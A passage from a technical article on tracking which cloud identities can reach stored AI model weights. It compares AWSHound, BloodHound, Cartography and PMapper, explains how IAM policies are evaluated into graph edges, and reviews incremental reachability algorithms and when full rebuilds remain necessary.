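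This seems to conflict with the company's claim that a mature organisation sees thousands of changes a day, but both could be true. In a directory with hundreds of thousands of objects, a few thousand changes leave nearly all of them unchanged. The average rate of change is still a poor guide for weights, because a single change can open an attack path to them. If change B is already in force and the team makes change A just after the daily collection, the graph misses 42 principals for almost 24 hours. The advice also covers Active Directory and Azure but not AWS, where release tools may create and alter roles all day.

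When a collection shows that someone has left a group, BloodHound Enterprise updates the graph. But it doesn't immediately delete an object that a collection fails to find. SpecterOps explains that an object may be missing even if it still exists, for example because of a technical fault or because the collection covered a different part of the network. BloodHound records when it last found each object and, by default, deletes it after seven days without finding it again, or three days for a session.

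The evaluation bucket from the earlier example shows why this is sensible. With that bucket on the list of weight stores and before changes A and B, the reach set has 27 members, and 21 of them (the evaluation role and the 20 testers) are in a separate account. Suppose the collector loses its permission to read that account. If the pipeline deleted everything it couldn't see, the reach set would drop to 6 overnight, and the security team might mistake this for an improvement. With BloodHound's rule, it would stay at 27 for a week and then drop to 6. This gives the team seven days to fix the collector, but only if the team knows it has failed.

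Keeping objects for longer also leaves deleted ones in the graph. BloodHound keeps a deleted user as long as another object's permissions still refer to it, because it counts each reference as a sighting. Active Directory may also have a recycle bin, which keeps deleted objects for 180 days by default. BloodHound's seven days start only after that, so a deleted user can remain in the graph for 187 days. These deleted objects can make the reach set too large. A collector that receives change events can often remove an object without waiting a week, once a deletion event arrives and the provider then confirms that the object doesn't exist.

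The table compares these designs, including what each does when it misses a change event.

| Design | What triggers a read | What it reads | How it recovers from a missed event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scan, as in BloodHound Enterprise | The clock | Everything in scope | Doesn't use events; the next scan finds the change |
| CloudTrail and EventBridge, with re-reading | A logged request that changes something | The object that changed | Only through a later event about the same object, or a separate full scan |
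| AWS Config, continuous recording | A detected change, plus periodic checks | The changed resource and those related to it | The periodic checks |
| IAM Access Analyzer, external access | A change to a resource policy, plus the clock | The changed policy, or all resource policies | The periodic scan, within 24 hours |
| Google Cloud feed | A change to a watched resource or policy | The prior and new states, from the message itself | A mismatch in the next message's prior state, or a fresh read of the inventory |
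| Entra delta query | The clock, or a notification | Objects changed since the last query | The next query returns the change; after seven days, a full read |
| Incremental extraction (Okta) | The clock | What the log shows as new or changed | A full extraction every seven days by default |
| Audit log scheduling (SharePoint Online) | The clock, if the log shows relevant activity | Everything in the source | A full extraction at least every seven days by default |

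## Turning policy documents into graph edges

After collection, the evaluator must turn thousands of policy documents into edges. AWS offers a simulator that tests whether a principal may take an action, but it checks one principal at a time and doesn't follow chains. A mid-size organisation has tens of thousands of principals, according to SpecterOps, so graphing tools instead apply AWS's rules to an offline copy of the policies.

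AWSHound, SpecterOps' free collector, builds the graph in three phases: collect, process and emit. Each phase has its own command, so a team can inspect the results before running the next one.

### Reading and expanding the policies

In the first phase, AWSHound only reads data, using nine collectors. The IAM collector gets every user, group, role and policy in an account through a single type of request. The collector for S3, AWS's file storage service, is off by default because it is usually the most expensive to run. A developer with weights in S3 has to turn it on, or the graph will contain no buckets.

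A policy may allow "s3:\*", which means every S3 action, or everything except a few named actions. AWSHound first expands these into lists of individual actions so that it can check whether a role may, for example, read a file. It also fills in variables, such as a placeholder for the caller's user name. If a policy allows every action in AWS, AWSHound keeps the wildcard because the full list would be enormous.

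AWSHound takes the names of actions from a catalogue built into the program. An old copy won't recognise actions that AWS has added since its release, so a graph can be out of date even when the snapshot is fresh. The team needs to update the program as well as the data.

### Removing what other policies block

For each principal, AWSHound adds up what its own policies and its groups' policies allow. One matching policy is enough to grant a permission. It then applies policies that can only take permissions away. One is the permissions boundary, which sets the most that a user or role's own policies can grant. Others are service control policies. A company can attach these to the whole organisation, a group of accounts or a single account, and every level must allow the action.

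For a principal in one group of accounts, the permissions that remain are

$$E = (I \cap B \cap S_{\text{org}} \cap S_{\text{group}} \cap S_{\text{account}}) \setminus D$$

where $I$ is what the identity policies allow, $B$ is the boundary, the three $S$ terms are the service control policies at each level, and $D$ is everything explicitly denied. If the principal has no boundary, $B$ includes every action. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the same rule: the result is the intersection of all three types of policy.

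SpecterOps gives the example of a deployment role whose policy allows it to create Lambda functions, change their code and choose the role they run as. Under that policy alone, it could create a function that runs as an administrator. But its permissions boundary allows only creating functions, changing their code and writing logs. Leaving out the permission to choose a role is enough to remove it, even without an explicit deny, so AWSHound draws no edge for it. A tool that read only the role's own policy would report a path that doesn't exist.

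The boundary closes only that route, though. The deployment role can still change the code of existing functions, so it can take control of any function that already runs as an administrator. Change B creates the same kind of access in the running example.

A boundary could block change B as well. Suppose changes A and B are both in force, but the deployment role's boundary omits the permission to change code. The true reach set is then 7, but a tool that ignored boundaries would report 48. If someone later added that permission to the boundary, the reach set would grow from 7 to 48 without any edit to the deployment role's own policy.

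### Adding the resource's own policy

The evaluator then checks whether the resource's policy also allows the access. AWS has no single rule for this check, so AWSHound uses a different rule for each kind of resource.

| Resource | Caller in the same account | Caller in another account |
|---|---|---|
| S3 bucket or Lambda function | Either the caller's policy or the resource's policy is enough | Both must allow the action |
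| Role that the caller wants to assume | Both must allow it | Both must allow it |
| Encryption key | The key's policy comes first | AWSHound draws no edge |
| Virtual machine | Only the caller's policy counts | AWSHound draws no edge |

AWSHound checks three layers of permissions for a key and stops at the first match. It first checks whether the key's policy covers the request directly. If that policy instead delegates authority to the account, AWSHound checks the caller's own policies. Last, it checks for a grant, a separate permission to use the key for certain operations.

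AWSHound may miss real paths because it requires both a role's trust policy and the caller's own policy to allow the caller to assume the role. AWS says the trust policy must explicitly allow the caller, but that doesn't mean the caller's own policy must too. A trust policy may be able to grant access on its own, as a bucket policy can. If so, and the training role's trust policy named the five researchers as individual users, they could all assume the role without a matching permission of their own, but AWSHound would report a reach set of 1 instead of 6. A team can settle the question by testing one such user and one role.

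Boundaries have an exception too. If a bucket's policy names a user in the same account, that user can read the bucket even if their boundary leaves out S3, unless a policy explicitly denies access. If the bucket's policy names a role, the boundary does limit it, so an evaluator that treats users and roles alike will get one of them wrong.

### Conditions that depend on the request

Many policies apply only under certain conditions, such as when the caller has used multi-factor authentication or is on a particular network. Nobody can check these conditions offline, because the request hasn't happened yet. AWSHound marks such a condition as unknown, keeps any permission it can't rule out, and ignores any denial it can't confirm. SpecterOps therefore calls the resulting paths "hypothetical". AWSHound records the conditions on the edges, so an investigator can see what else an attacker would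 need.

This makes the reach set too large, which can hide an improvement. Suppose the developer adds a policy to the weights bucket that denies every request from outside the company network. Stolen credentials would then not open the bucket from outside that network, but AWSHound would still report 48 principals because it ignores the new denial. The team should therefore record such protections separately and not judge them by whether the count falls.

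When AWSHound can't collect a key's policy, it does the opposite and treats the policy as granting nothing. A pipeline that requires decrypt permission for any path to the weights could then report that nobody can reach them, so it should mark that result as unknown.

### Which edges count as steps

Only 36 of AWSHound's 156 kinds of edge can be part of an attack path. SpecterOps' *Traversable Edges* explains that BloodHound follows an edge if someone who controls the node at its start can gain enough control of the node at its end to use that node's outgoing edges. The edge from a role to an attached policy doesn't qualify, because a permissions boundary may block everything the policy grants. AWSHound keeps the other 120 for searches, such as finding every role that trusts an outside account.

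Some permissions are dangerous mainly in combination. For example, someone can become an administrator of an AWS account if they are allowed to create a role, attach a policy to it and assume it. Being able only to create roles gets them a role with no permissions. If each permission had its own edge, an investigator would have to spot the combination. AWSHound finds such combinations and draws a single composite edge from the principal to the account. The edge records which policy granted each permission, so the team knows what to fix. BloodHound does something similar in Active Directory.

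Composite edges usually end at an account, so the search also has to follow edges from the account to the resources inside it. An administrator of the account that holds the weights can therefore have a path to anything in that account, including the training role.

Pointing the edge at the account also covers identities that don't exist yet, which can't be nodes in the graph. In an example from AWS's documentation, an administrator lets an employee create users. The employee's own boundary allows no S3 actions, but he can create a user who has access to S3. AWS acknowledges that the administrator is in effect trusting him with S3. An evaluator that checked only the employee's permissions would find no S3 access.

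For encrypted weights, the developer has to add the last step itself. AWSHound draws an edge when a principal can decrypt with a key, but the path search doesn't follow it, because decrypting data doesn't give anyone control of another identity. The developer can query the graph for principals that have both permissions:

$$D_w = \{\,p : p \text{ may read } w\,\} \cap \{\,p : p \text{ may decrypt with the key of } w\,\}$$

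A backward search from $D_w$ then finds everyone who can take control of one of those principals. The query must also include AWSHound's separate edges for principals that can edit the key's policy, because the search doesn't follow those edges either.

### Output and running time

In the emit phase, AWSHound merges duplicate nodes and edges and writes the graph to a compressed file. The team can load the file into BloodHound by hand or, for scheduled rebuilds, through its API. The free version of BloodHound runs on the team's own machines, so the map of paths to the weights doesn't have to leave the company.

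SpecterOps says the run over more than 500 accounts took about 15 minutes and produced 160,000 nodes and 10.5 million edges, or roughly 66 edges per node. Building the edges took about 13 of those minutes, at roughly 13,000 edges per second. Nodes are quick to build because each is little more than a name and a few properties, while each edge requires the evaluator to combine several policies.

These are SpecterOps's own figures from a single run. They exclude the time needed to collect the policies and load the graph into BloodHound, and SpecterOps doesn't describe the computer it used. It also hasn't said how often AWSHound's edges match AWS's actual access decisions. A developer could test this by having a sample of roles try to read a harmless file stored in the weights bucket and encrypted with the same key as the weights.

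SpecterOps also sells AWS analysis in BloodHound Enterprise. According to its *Defend AWS Environments with BloodHound Enterprise* (2026), the analysis combines the same policy types and covers more than 20 resource types. The company says the analysis keeps false positives in privilege escalation "to near zero", but its launch announcement gives no test results.

### Tools that record less or evaluate differently

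Cartography, an open-source tool, collects assets from more than 30 platforms and records how they relate. SpecterOps is broadly right that it does this without checking whether permissions authorise an action, but Cartography does map some permissions. Cartography's *Permissions Mapping* says calculating and storing all of them is infeasible, so the tool maps only those listed in a file, which by default includes read access to S3. The document describes matching these against a principal's own policies and doesn't mention boundaries. AWSHound doesn't map every permission either, because it has only 156 kinds of edge.

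A team could add its own rules to Cartography's file, but Cartography adds an edge if a principal has any one of the permissions in a rule. A single rule therefore can't require permission both to read the weights and to decrypt them. The team would need two rules and a query that finds principals matching both.

Cartography's wide coverage is useful because attacks often begin outside AWS. SpecterOps says that in 2025 an attacker broke into the code repositories of Salesloft, a sales software company, and then into an AWS environment that held access tokens for its customers' systems. The attacker stole data from more than 700 organisations. A graph of AWS alone would have missed the start of that path. BloodHound Enterprise can combine AWS with Microsoft's directories, Okta and GitHub in one graph.

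PMapper, an open-source tool published by the security firm NCC Group, does evaluate permissions, but its nodes are only users and roles. In the running example, its graph would have an edge directly from the deployment role to the export role, with no node for the job between them. DEF CON's *Principal Mapper (PMapper)* explains that a query checks what a principal may do and then what it could do through other principals. For example, if a user can't read a file, PMapper checks whether they could start a machine with a role that can read it.

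Steringer (2021), in *Tool Release*, says PMapper's simulator handles all types of policy. But according to NCC Group's *Releases*, PMapper's test for administrators didn't support service control policies, which set organisation-wide limits on permissions, until a later version. Earlier versions may therefore have counted some roles as administrators even though these policies restricted them. SpecterOps says it hasn't checked how thoroughly PMapper evaluates policies.

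PMapper's graphs are much smaller. tecRacer's *Map out your IAM with PMapper* (2021) shows a graph of one account with 153 nodes and 303 edges, or about two edges per node. PMapper marks 37 of the nodes as administrators, which it defines as principals that can perform any operation on any resource. If that account had held model weights, all 37 would have been in the reach set.

### A model that groups permissions

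*Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (Sitharaman, Karim and colleagues, 2025) proposes a hypergraph, in which one edge can join any number of nodes. A single edge might connect a role, a type of resource and a policy, with a label listing the permitted actions. To check access, the program finds the overlap between these groups instead of following edges one at a time. The paper claims that finding privilege problems in a system of size $n$ takes time proportional to $n \log n$.

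The researchers tested this in a Python simulation with invented policies, 200 to 4,000 users and up to 400 roles. They compared it with a graph that matches attributes of users and resources, and with one that arranges them in a hierarchy. At the largest size, they reported these results:

| Model | Edges | Detection time | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute matching | 16 million | 1.2 seconds | 18% |
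| Hierarchy | 4,000 | 0.45 seconds | 8% |
| Hypergraph | 252,000 | 0.12 seconds | 6% |

Some of these numbers are hard to accept. The edge counts almost exactly match $n^2$, $n$ and $n^{1.5}$ for $n = 4{,}000$, so they may come from the paper's formulas rather than from the simulated graphs. Each user had one to five roles, so the hierarchy would need about 12,000 edges for those assignments alone. The paper also describes, without explanation, a case in which all three models took longer with only 250 users (4.2, 1.1 and 0.3 seconds) than with 4,000.

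The formal model also fits attack paths poorly. It requires every edge on a path to permit the operation under test, such as reading a file. But the engineers in the running example reach the weights by replacing code, which is a different operation, so the model wouldn't count their path. The formula for combining permissions keeps only those that all the relevant edges share. If one edge let a user read a bucket and another let the same user write to it, the formula would grant neither permission, whereas AWS would grant both.

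Even if the speeds are right, they apply only to searching a finished graph. The paper gives the complexity of building the hypergraph as $n^2$ and treats building as a one-time step, but a team tracking a changing cloud would have to repeat it at every full rebuild. In AWSHound's run, building edges took most of the time, so a faster search would help little. The paper leaves to future work how to update the hypergraph after a policy change.

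## Updating reachability without rebuilding the whole graph

AWSHound took 15 minutes per rebuild for one large organisation. At that speed, rebuilding after every change in a cloud that changes 1,000 times a day would take 250 hours of processing a day, enough to keep more than ten machines running constantly. A team could instead run rebuilds back to back, 96 a day, with about ten changes in each. But a change that arrived just after a rebuild began would have to wait for the next one to finish, so the reach set could lag by half an hour, plus collection time.

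Most changes affect only a small part of the graph, so a full rebuild mostly repeats earlier work. An incremental pipeline keeps the old results, re-evaluates the edges that each change could affect, and then updates the reach set. Evaluating edges is slow but easy to limit to those edges. The reach set is quick to calculate from scratch, but updating it correctly is harder than it looks.

### Re-evaluating only the affected edges

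The evaluator can keep a *dependency index*, which lists the edges that depend on each policy. Whenever it reads a policy to decide whether an edge exists, it adds the edge to that policy's entry. When someone edits the policy, the pipeline looks up the entry and re-evaluates only the edges listed there.

The index also has to cover edges that the evaluator ruled out. AWSHound records which policy granted each edge, but that doesn't help with a policy that blocks an edge. In the earlier example, the deployment role's permissions boundary blocks change B, so the graph has no edge from that role to the export job. If someone relaxed the boundary, an index of existing edges would have no entry for the missing edge, and the reported reach set would stay at 7 instead of rising to 48.

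The pipeline can solve this with an index of which principals each policy or boundary applies to. When one changes, the pipeline re-evaluates all of those principals' permissions. Listing every pair of principal and resource that the evaluator has checked would also work, but the list would be enormous because it would include the many pairs with no access. The index also needs entries for bucket and key policies, since in the earlier example of the backup role, an edit to the key's policy was enough to create an edge to the weights.

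A new role or bucket has no entry, so the pipeline must evaluate it in full. That includes checking it against policies that could cover it without naming it, such as a trust policy for the whole account.

A policy's *fan-out* is the number of edges that depend on it. The table estimates fan-out from AWSHound's run, which averaged about 66 edges per node and built roughly 13,000 edges a second. The numbers of roles and users are invented.

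| What someone edits | Whose edges need re-evaluating | Edges | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One role's own policy | That role's | 66 | 5 milliseconds |
| A policy shared by 500 roles | All 500 roles' | 33,000 | 2.5 seconds |
| The policy of a group with 2,000 users | All 2,000 users' | 132,000 | 10 seconds |
| An organisation-wide limit | Everyone's | 10.5 million | 13 minutes |

Adding a user to a group costs far less than editing the group's policy, because only that user's edges can change.

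Suppose the day's 1,000 changes consist of 940 edits to single roles, 50 to shared policies, 9 to group policies and 1 to an organisation-wide limit. Re-evaluating the affected edges would take about 17 minutes, compared with 250 hours for full rebuilds. The organisation-wide change would account for nearly four-fifths of the 17 minutes, but the pipeline can often reduce this by comparing the limit's old and new versions. If the company has only added a denial of one Lambda action, the pipeline needs to check only the edges that rely on that action. It can ignore pairs that had no edge before, because a denial can't create one.

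These are estimates, since SpecterOps describes only full runs of AWSHound. It says the run contained 53,466 "edge build units", or about 15 milliseconds each, but doesn't define a unit or say whether one can run separately. It says it would most like to shorten the 13-minute edge build.

Tools in other fields already work this way. Network verification tools check where switches and routers will send traffic, and a new rule in a switch is much like a new policy in a cloud. *Delta-net* (2017) gives a small example of adding a rule to one switch, where an older tool, Veriflow, goes through all four rules in the network and Delta-net inspects only the two in that switch. *Janus* (2025) applies a similar idea to DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. When a record changes, Janus rebuilds only the affected name server's table and can reuse cached results from earlier checks.

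*VERCEL* (2024) reports an average of 53 microseconds to check a rule change on data from Stanford's campus network, 8 times faster than Veriflow and 164 times faster than NetPlumber. Delta-net was faster still, but it handles only forwarding rules, not filters. All four tools are built for live updates, so the comparison doesn't show how much time any of them saves over a full rebuild. Cloud policies are also more complicated than most network rules, so it's unrealistic to expect to evaluate them in microseconds.

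Fan-out limits the savings in these fields too. *Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties* (2026) tested a method that re-checks a program after someone edits it. The method was 1.06 to 110 times faster than checking the whole program again, and the gain shrank when the edited function had strong dependencies on other functions.

### Searching backwards from the weights

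Once the edges are right, a backward search finds the reach set. It starts at the weight stores and repeatedly asks which nodes have an edge to a node it has already found:

```
marked = all weight stores
queue  = all weight stores

while queue is not empty:
    v = take the next node from queue
    for each usable edge u -> v:
        if u is not in marked:
            add u to marked
            add u to queue

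reach set = the principals in marked
```

A usable edge is one that a path may follow. The last step into an encrypted weight store requires permission to both read and decrypt. The graph needs to store each node's incoming edges so that the program can find them without searching every edge.

The search adds each node to the queue at most once and looks at each edge at most once, so its running time is proportional to the number of nodes plus the number of edges. For AWSHound's graph, that is at most 10.7 million steps. If each step took 100 nanoseconds, about as long as a slow memory lookup, the search would take around a second.

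It would usually take much less, because the search looks only at edges that lead into nodes it has marked and so never visits parts of the cloud that have no path to the weights. In the running example, before change A or B, it visits only the bucket, the training role and the five researchers.

### Adding an edge

When a new edge appears, the pipeline can extend the existing reach set without recomputing it. If the edge leads from an unmarked node to a marked one, the pipeline marks the unmarked node and searches backwards from it. Otherwise, it only stores the edge.

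Suppose the team first makes change B, which lets the deployment role replace the export job's code. The new edge leads to the export job, which has no path to the weights yet, so the reach set stays at 6. Change A then adds an edge from the export role to the bucket. The bucket is already marked, so the pipeline marks the export role and searches backwards through the job and the deployment role to the 40 engineers. It follows 43 edges and adds 42 principals, bringing the reach set to 48.

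If the team makes change A first, the pipeline marks the export role and the job straight away. Change B then adds the deployment role and the engineers. The result is the same in either order, and the pipeline never marks a node twice. The total time to process any number of additions is therefore proportional to the final number of edges, according to *Improved Algorithms for Decremental Single-Source Reachability on Directed Graphs* (2016). If nobody removes anything, processing a year of additions takes about as long as one full search of the graph at the end of that year.

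### Removing an edge

If the team then withdraws change A, the export role can no longer read the bucket directly, but it may still have a path to the weights. If it can also assume the training role, it still has one, and so does every engineer who can reach the export role. The pipeline has to look for other paths before it removes any of them from the set of identities that can reach the weights.

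One shortcut is to count each node's edges to marked nodes. When one of those edges disappears, the count falls by one, and a node whose count reaches zero leaves the reach set. This works in the simple case. Withdrawing change A takes the export role's count from 1 to 0. The same then happens to the job, the deployment role and the engineers in turn, and the reach set returns to 6.

Counting fails when edges form a loop, and in a cloud, two roles that can assume each other are enough to form one. Suppose the account also has a repair role, and it and the export role can assume each other. With changes A and B in force, the reach set has 49 members. The export role has a count of 2, one for the bucket and one for the repair role. The repair role has a count of 1, for the export role.

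When the team withdraws change A, the export role's count falls to 1. Neither role's count reaches zero, because each role still has an edge to the other, so the pipeline keeps both, along with the deployment role and the engineers. It still reports 49 principals, although only the original 6 can now reach the weights. Overcounting is the more cautious error, but it would last until the next full rebuild, and the team would see no drop in the count after removing the permission.

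### Delete-and-rederive

The usual remedy comes from Datalog, a language for drawing conclusions from facts by means of rules. The reach set needs two rules. A principal is in it if it can read a weight store, and also if it has an edge to another node that is in it:

$$\text{reach}(x) \leftarrow \text{edge}(x,y),\ \text{reach}(y)$$

This rule is recursive, because it uses the reach set to define the reach set. *A Differential Datalog Interpreter* (2023) describes *delete-and-rederive* as the most used method for withdrawing facts from such a program. It first removes everything that might depend on the lost fact, using one new rule for each condition in the original:

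$$\text{remove}(x) \leftarrow \text{lost edge}(x,y),\ \text{reach}(y)$$

$$\text{remove}(x) \leftarrow \text{edge}(x,y),\ \text{remove}(y)$$

Then it restores any node that still has an edge to a surviving member of the set, and after that any node with an edge to a restored node.

In the loop example, the lost edge runs from the export role to the bucket. The pipeline removes the export role from the reach set, then the repair role and the job, then the deployment role and the 40 engineers. It then looks for nodes to restore. The export role's only remaining edge leads to the repair role, whose only edge leads back, and both have been removed. The pipeline therefore restores no nodes, and the reach set correctly has a size of 6.

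If the repair role can also assume the training role, the pipeline removes the same nodes as before, but it then adds the repair role back because the training role was never removed. Next it adds back the export role, which can assume the repair role, and then the job, the deployment role and the engineers.

| Stage | Loop with no other path | Repair role can also assume the training role |
|---|---|---|
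| Before the team withdraws change A | 49 | 49 |
| After removal | 6 | 6 |
| After restoration | 6 | 49 |

In the right-hand column, the pipeline removed 43 principals and then restored all of them. It should publish the new reach set only after the restoration step, or the security team might briefly see a figure of 6 and think the problem is solved.

*Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations* (Hu, Motik and Horrocks, 2017) tests ways to avoid this wasted work. One of them, the backward/forward algorithm, looks for another path before removing anything. In the example above, it would check the export role, then the repair role, find the training role and stop without removing anyone.

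Another approach is to bring back the counts but split them, giving each fact one counter for its recursive derivations and one for the others. In the reach set, the non-recursive counter would show whether a principal can read the weights directly, in which case the principal stays. The algorithm checks the recursive counter only after the removal step has finished. By then, removing each of the two roles in the loop has reduced the other's recursive count to zero, so neither is restored by mistake.

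Hu and colleagues measured how long each method took to delete 1,000 facts, averaged over ten trials. Times are in seconds.

| Data | Delete-and-rederive | The same, with counters | Backward/forward | The same, with one counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic benchmark, 255 million facts | 1,186 | 179 | 32 | 1.2 |
| Archaeological records, 19 million facts | 1,742 | 1,144 | 653 | 561 |
| Paths in a random graph, 3 million facts | 1,685 | 10.5 | 253 | 247 |

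The random graph, which has 100,000 nodes and a million edges, is the closest of these to an attack graph. The program follows paths from a single starting point, although it also records path lengths, which a reach set doesn't need. Plain delete-and-rederive took 28 minutes to remove 1,000 facts. In a separate test, Hu and colleagues deleted 2% of the facts, and recomputing everything took 68 seconds. That deletion eliminated about half of the conclusions, so a full recomputation would normally take longer. Even at twice the time, it would have been much faster than three of the four methods.

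On the archaeological records, delete-and-rederive with counters took between a third of a second and 95 minutes to delete 1,000 facts, depending on which facts the researchers chose. The time varied because the records included a set of places that were all related to one another, and removing one link between them meant rechecking all the others. An account where many roles can assume one another has the same structure.

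Some permissions also expire. *Incremental Maintenance of DatalogMTL Materialisations* (2025) extends delete-and-rederive to rules about when facts hold, and proves that the updated result matches a full recalculation. A pipeline could use such rules for access that an engineer has for a few hours.

### What experiments on changing graphs found

*Fully Dynamic Single-Source Reachability in Practice* (Hanauer, Henzinger and Schulz, 2019) studies nearly the same problem as maintaining the reach set. It tracks which nodes one starting node can reach as edges are added and removed. Reversing every edge turns this into tracking which nodes can reach one target, and a pipeline with several weight stores can connect them all to a single artificial target.

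Their simplest method chooses one edge for each node in the set, the next step on some path to the target. These edges form a tree, so they can't form a loop. If an edge outside the tree disappears, nothing needs to change. If a tree edge disappears, the program rechecks only the nodes whose chosen path used it. In the loop example, the repair role's chosen edge might lead to the training role. Withdrawing change A would then not affect the repair role, and the export role would rejoin the tree through the repair role.

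On random graphs with equal numbers of additions and removals, this method still spent 94% to 99% of its updating time on removals. A few removals were extremely slow. In one set of 20 graphs, a single removal took about 10 minutes, while no removal on the other 19 graphs took more than 150 milliseconds. More elaborate methods sometimes took over an hour for one removal.

A simple rule fixed most of this. If more than a quarter of all nodes need rechecking, the program stops and searches again from scratch. With that rule, the total time for all removals on a graph averaged 0.6 seconds across those 20 graphs. Such low thresholds made removals up to 307 times faster on average.

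Hanauer and colleagues also tested the methods on real records of changing links between Wikipedia articles, with up to 2.2 million articles and 86 million updates. The tree method with the quarter rule was the fastest on these records, partly because at most 13% of removals affected the tree. The researchers recommend it for real networks whose edges last a long time, or where additions clearly outnumber removals. Permissions probably fit that description, but the study didn't include any permission data.

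### What theory allows

Theorists call a graph problem *incremental* if edges only appear, *decremental* if they only disappear, and *fully dynamic* if they do both. A cloud's identity graph both gains and loses edges, so updating its reachability is a fully dynamic problem, the hardest of the three.

The decremental problem has a good solution in theory. *Decremental Strongly-Connected Components and Single-Source Reachability in Near-Linear Time* (Bernstein, Probst and Wulff-Nilsen, 2019) gives a method that handles the removal of every edge in a graph with $n$ nodes and $m$ edges in an expected total time proportional to $m \log^4 n$. Searching from scratch takes time of about $m$ after each removal. With 160,000 nodes, $\log_2^4 n$ is about 90,000, so the method would become faster than repeated searching only after about 90,000 removals. Hanauer and colleagues left methods of this type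 out of their tests because they expected them to be much slower in practice.

More recently, *Partially Dynamic Single-Source Shortest Paths in Almost-Linear Time* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) presented methods that also keep approximate distances. A security team could use these to estimate how many steps separate each principal from the weights. The methods still identify exactly which nodes have no path at all. They handle either additions or removals, but not a mixture of the two.

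For mixed changes, there is evidence that no method can do much better than recalculating from scratch in the worst case. Bernstein and colleagues cite a result about keeping count of the nodes that a fixed source can reach, which is the size of the reach set with the edges reversed. A method that was always substantially faster than recalculating would lead to a breakthrough in matrix multiplication, which theorists have worked on for decades. *Unconditional Boolean Dynamic Lower Bounds from Disjointness* (2026) proves limits that don't depend on any such assumption, some of which apply even if edges are only added and the question is whether a path to one fixed target exists.

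Matrix-based methods are faster than a fresh search on very dense graphs, but attack graphs aren't dense enough. *Improved Algorithms for Decremental Single-Source Reachability on Directed Graphs* puts the best of these methods at $n^{1.575}$ steps per change. For AWSHound's graph that is about 157 million steps, roughly 15 times as many as searching the whole graph again. *Breaking Two Barriers for Dynamic Planar Reachability* (2026) gives a figure of $n^2$ steps per change for maintaining a complete table of which nodes can reach which others. That comes to 25.6 billion steps, most of them for pairs of nodes unrelated to the weights.

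A team that did want to track reachability between every pair of nodes would have better options. In *Faster Fully Dynamic Transitive Closure in Practice*, Hanauer, Henzinger and Schulz (2020) note that two large earlier studies found plain searching as good as the specialised methods on most graphs. Their newer methods were considerably faster than all the earlier ones.

### General-purpose frameworks and Google's Leopard

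A team can use a framework such as differential dataflow or DBSP instead of writing its own update method. A programmer writes an ordinary query, and the framework updates the answer when the data changes. It represents a new edge as +1 and a lost edge as −1, and passes these changes through the calculation.

These frameworks handle loops by keeping a separate record for each round of the search. In the loop example, the export role enters in round 1 because it can read the bucket, and the repair role enters in round 2 because it can assume the export role. The edge back from the export role to the repair role could only matter from round 3, so it can't support the export role's place in round 1. When the bucket edge disappears, the export role drops out of round 1 and the repair role drops out of round 2, so neither stays in the set.

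The framework must also decide when to stop. *Fixing the Fixpoint* (Yang, Chajed and Reps, 2026) shows that a commonly suggested rule of stopping at the first round in which nothing changes can give wrong answers. The paper's example has six nodes, which here represent the weights bucket (node 4) and five roles. At first, role 1 can assume role 2, role 2 can assume role 3, and role 3 can read the bucket. After the team reorganises, role 1 can assume only role 5, which can assume role 3, but role 3 can no longer read the bucket. Role 2 can now assume only role 6, which can read it.

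| Round | Joined before | Joined after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Role 3 | Role 6 | Yes |
| 2 | Role 2 | Role 2 | None |
| 3 | Role 1 | Nobody | Yes |

The program finds no change in round 2 and stops without detecting that role 1 has lost its path. It therefore reports a reach set of roles 1, 2 and 6, when only roles 2 and 6 belong there. The same rule would do more harm if the team later reversed the reorganisation, because the program would again stop at round 2 and miss role 1's new path to the weights.

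Yang and colleagues propose a safe stopping rule that requires the program's internal state to settle as well as its output. Feldera, a working implementation of DBSP, already uses a check of this kind. Yang and colleagues verified the proofs of their main results by computer. Their work covers Datalog queries, so it applies to the reach set, and they say similar problems exist in other frameworks, including differential dataflow.

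Google's 2019 paper *Zanzibar* describes how the company handles a related problem on a much larger scale, deciding who may open what across its services. Groups in Zanzibar can contain other groups, so checking whether a user belongs to one may mean following a long chain. An index called Leopard follows these chains in advance and stores the results. Leopard builds the index offline from periodic snapshots and keeps it current with a second layer that applies the changes made since. An attack graph can also combine a full build with a layer of updates. But Leopard covers only group membership, and an attack graph must also include steps such as replacing a job's code.

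### When to recalculate the reach set

A pipeline that protects only a few weight stores may not need a sophisticated update method. Evaluating edges might take so much longer than searching the graph that the pipeline could just repeat the search after every change.

The estimates above support this for a full rebuild, where evaluating the edges takes 13 minutes and the search takes about a second, but not for an edit to one role's policy. Re-evaluating that role's 66 edges takes about 5 milliseconds, so searching the whole graph would take around 200 times longer.

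Hanauer and colleagues also found that plain searching was slower than the update methods on random graphs of 100,000 nodes, no matter how often they queried the graph. This held even with improvements that made searching 7 to 16 times faster.

But a pipeline only needs a method that keeps up with incoming changes. Those tests ran 100,000 operations back to back, whereas a pipeline with 1,000 changes a day receives one every 86 seconds on average. A one-second search after each change would add about 17 minutes of processing a day, and the search would often be far shorter. With a reach set of 48 nodes and 66 edges leading into each, it would check about 3,300 edges, which takes less than a millisecond.

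So recalculating is a reasonable choice for most developers, even though evaluation doesn't always account for most of the computation. It avoids both the loop problem and the stopping problem because it keeps nothing from the previous search that could be wrong. It would stop being practical if changes arrived faster than about one a second and nearly every principal could reach the weights, or if the team wanted a reach set for every resource in the cloud. The tree method with the quarter rule would then be a sensible next step.

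A pipeline can go further and evaluate edges only when the search needs them. For each node it marks, it would look up only who could take control of that node. If the reach set were small, this could reduce the number of edges evaluated after an organisation-wide change from 10.5 million to a few thousand. But the team would no longer have a complete graph for investigating other attacks.

### Full rebuilds as a check

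Whichever method the pipeline uses to find the reach set, the set's edges carry over from one update to the next, along with any mistakes in them. The dependency index might omit a boundary, the collector might miss an event, or a framework might stop too early, all without producing an error message. A periodic full rebuild that ignores the index and all earlier results can reveal these failures.

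The team can rebuild the graph from the policies the pipeline already holds or from a new snapshot. A rebuild from the existing policies should match the updated graph exactly, so any difference means the updating went wrong. A rebuild from a new snapshot also tests whether collection missed anything. Before that comparison, the pipeline has to apply the changes that arrived during the scan so that both graphs reflect the same moment, or ordinary changes will look like faults.

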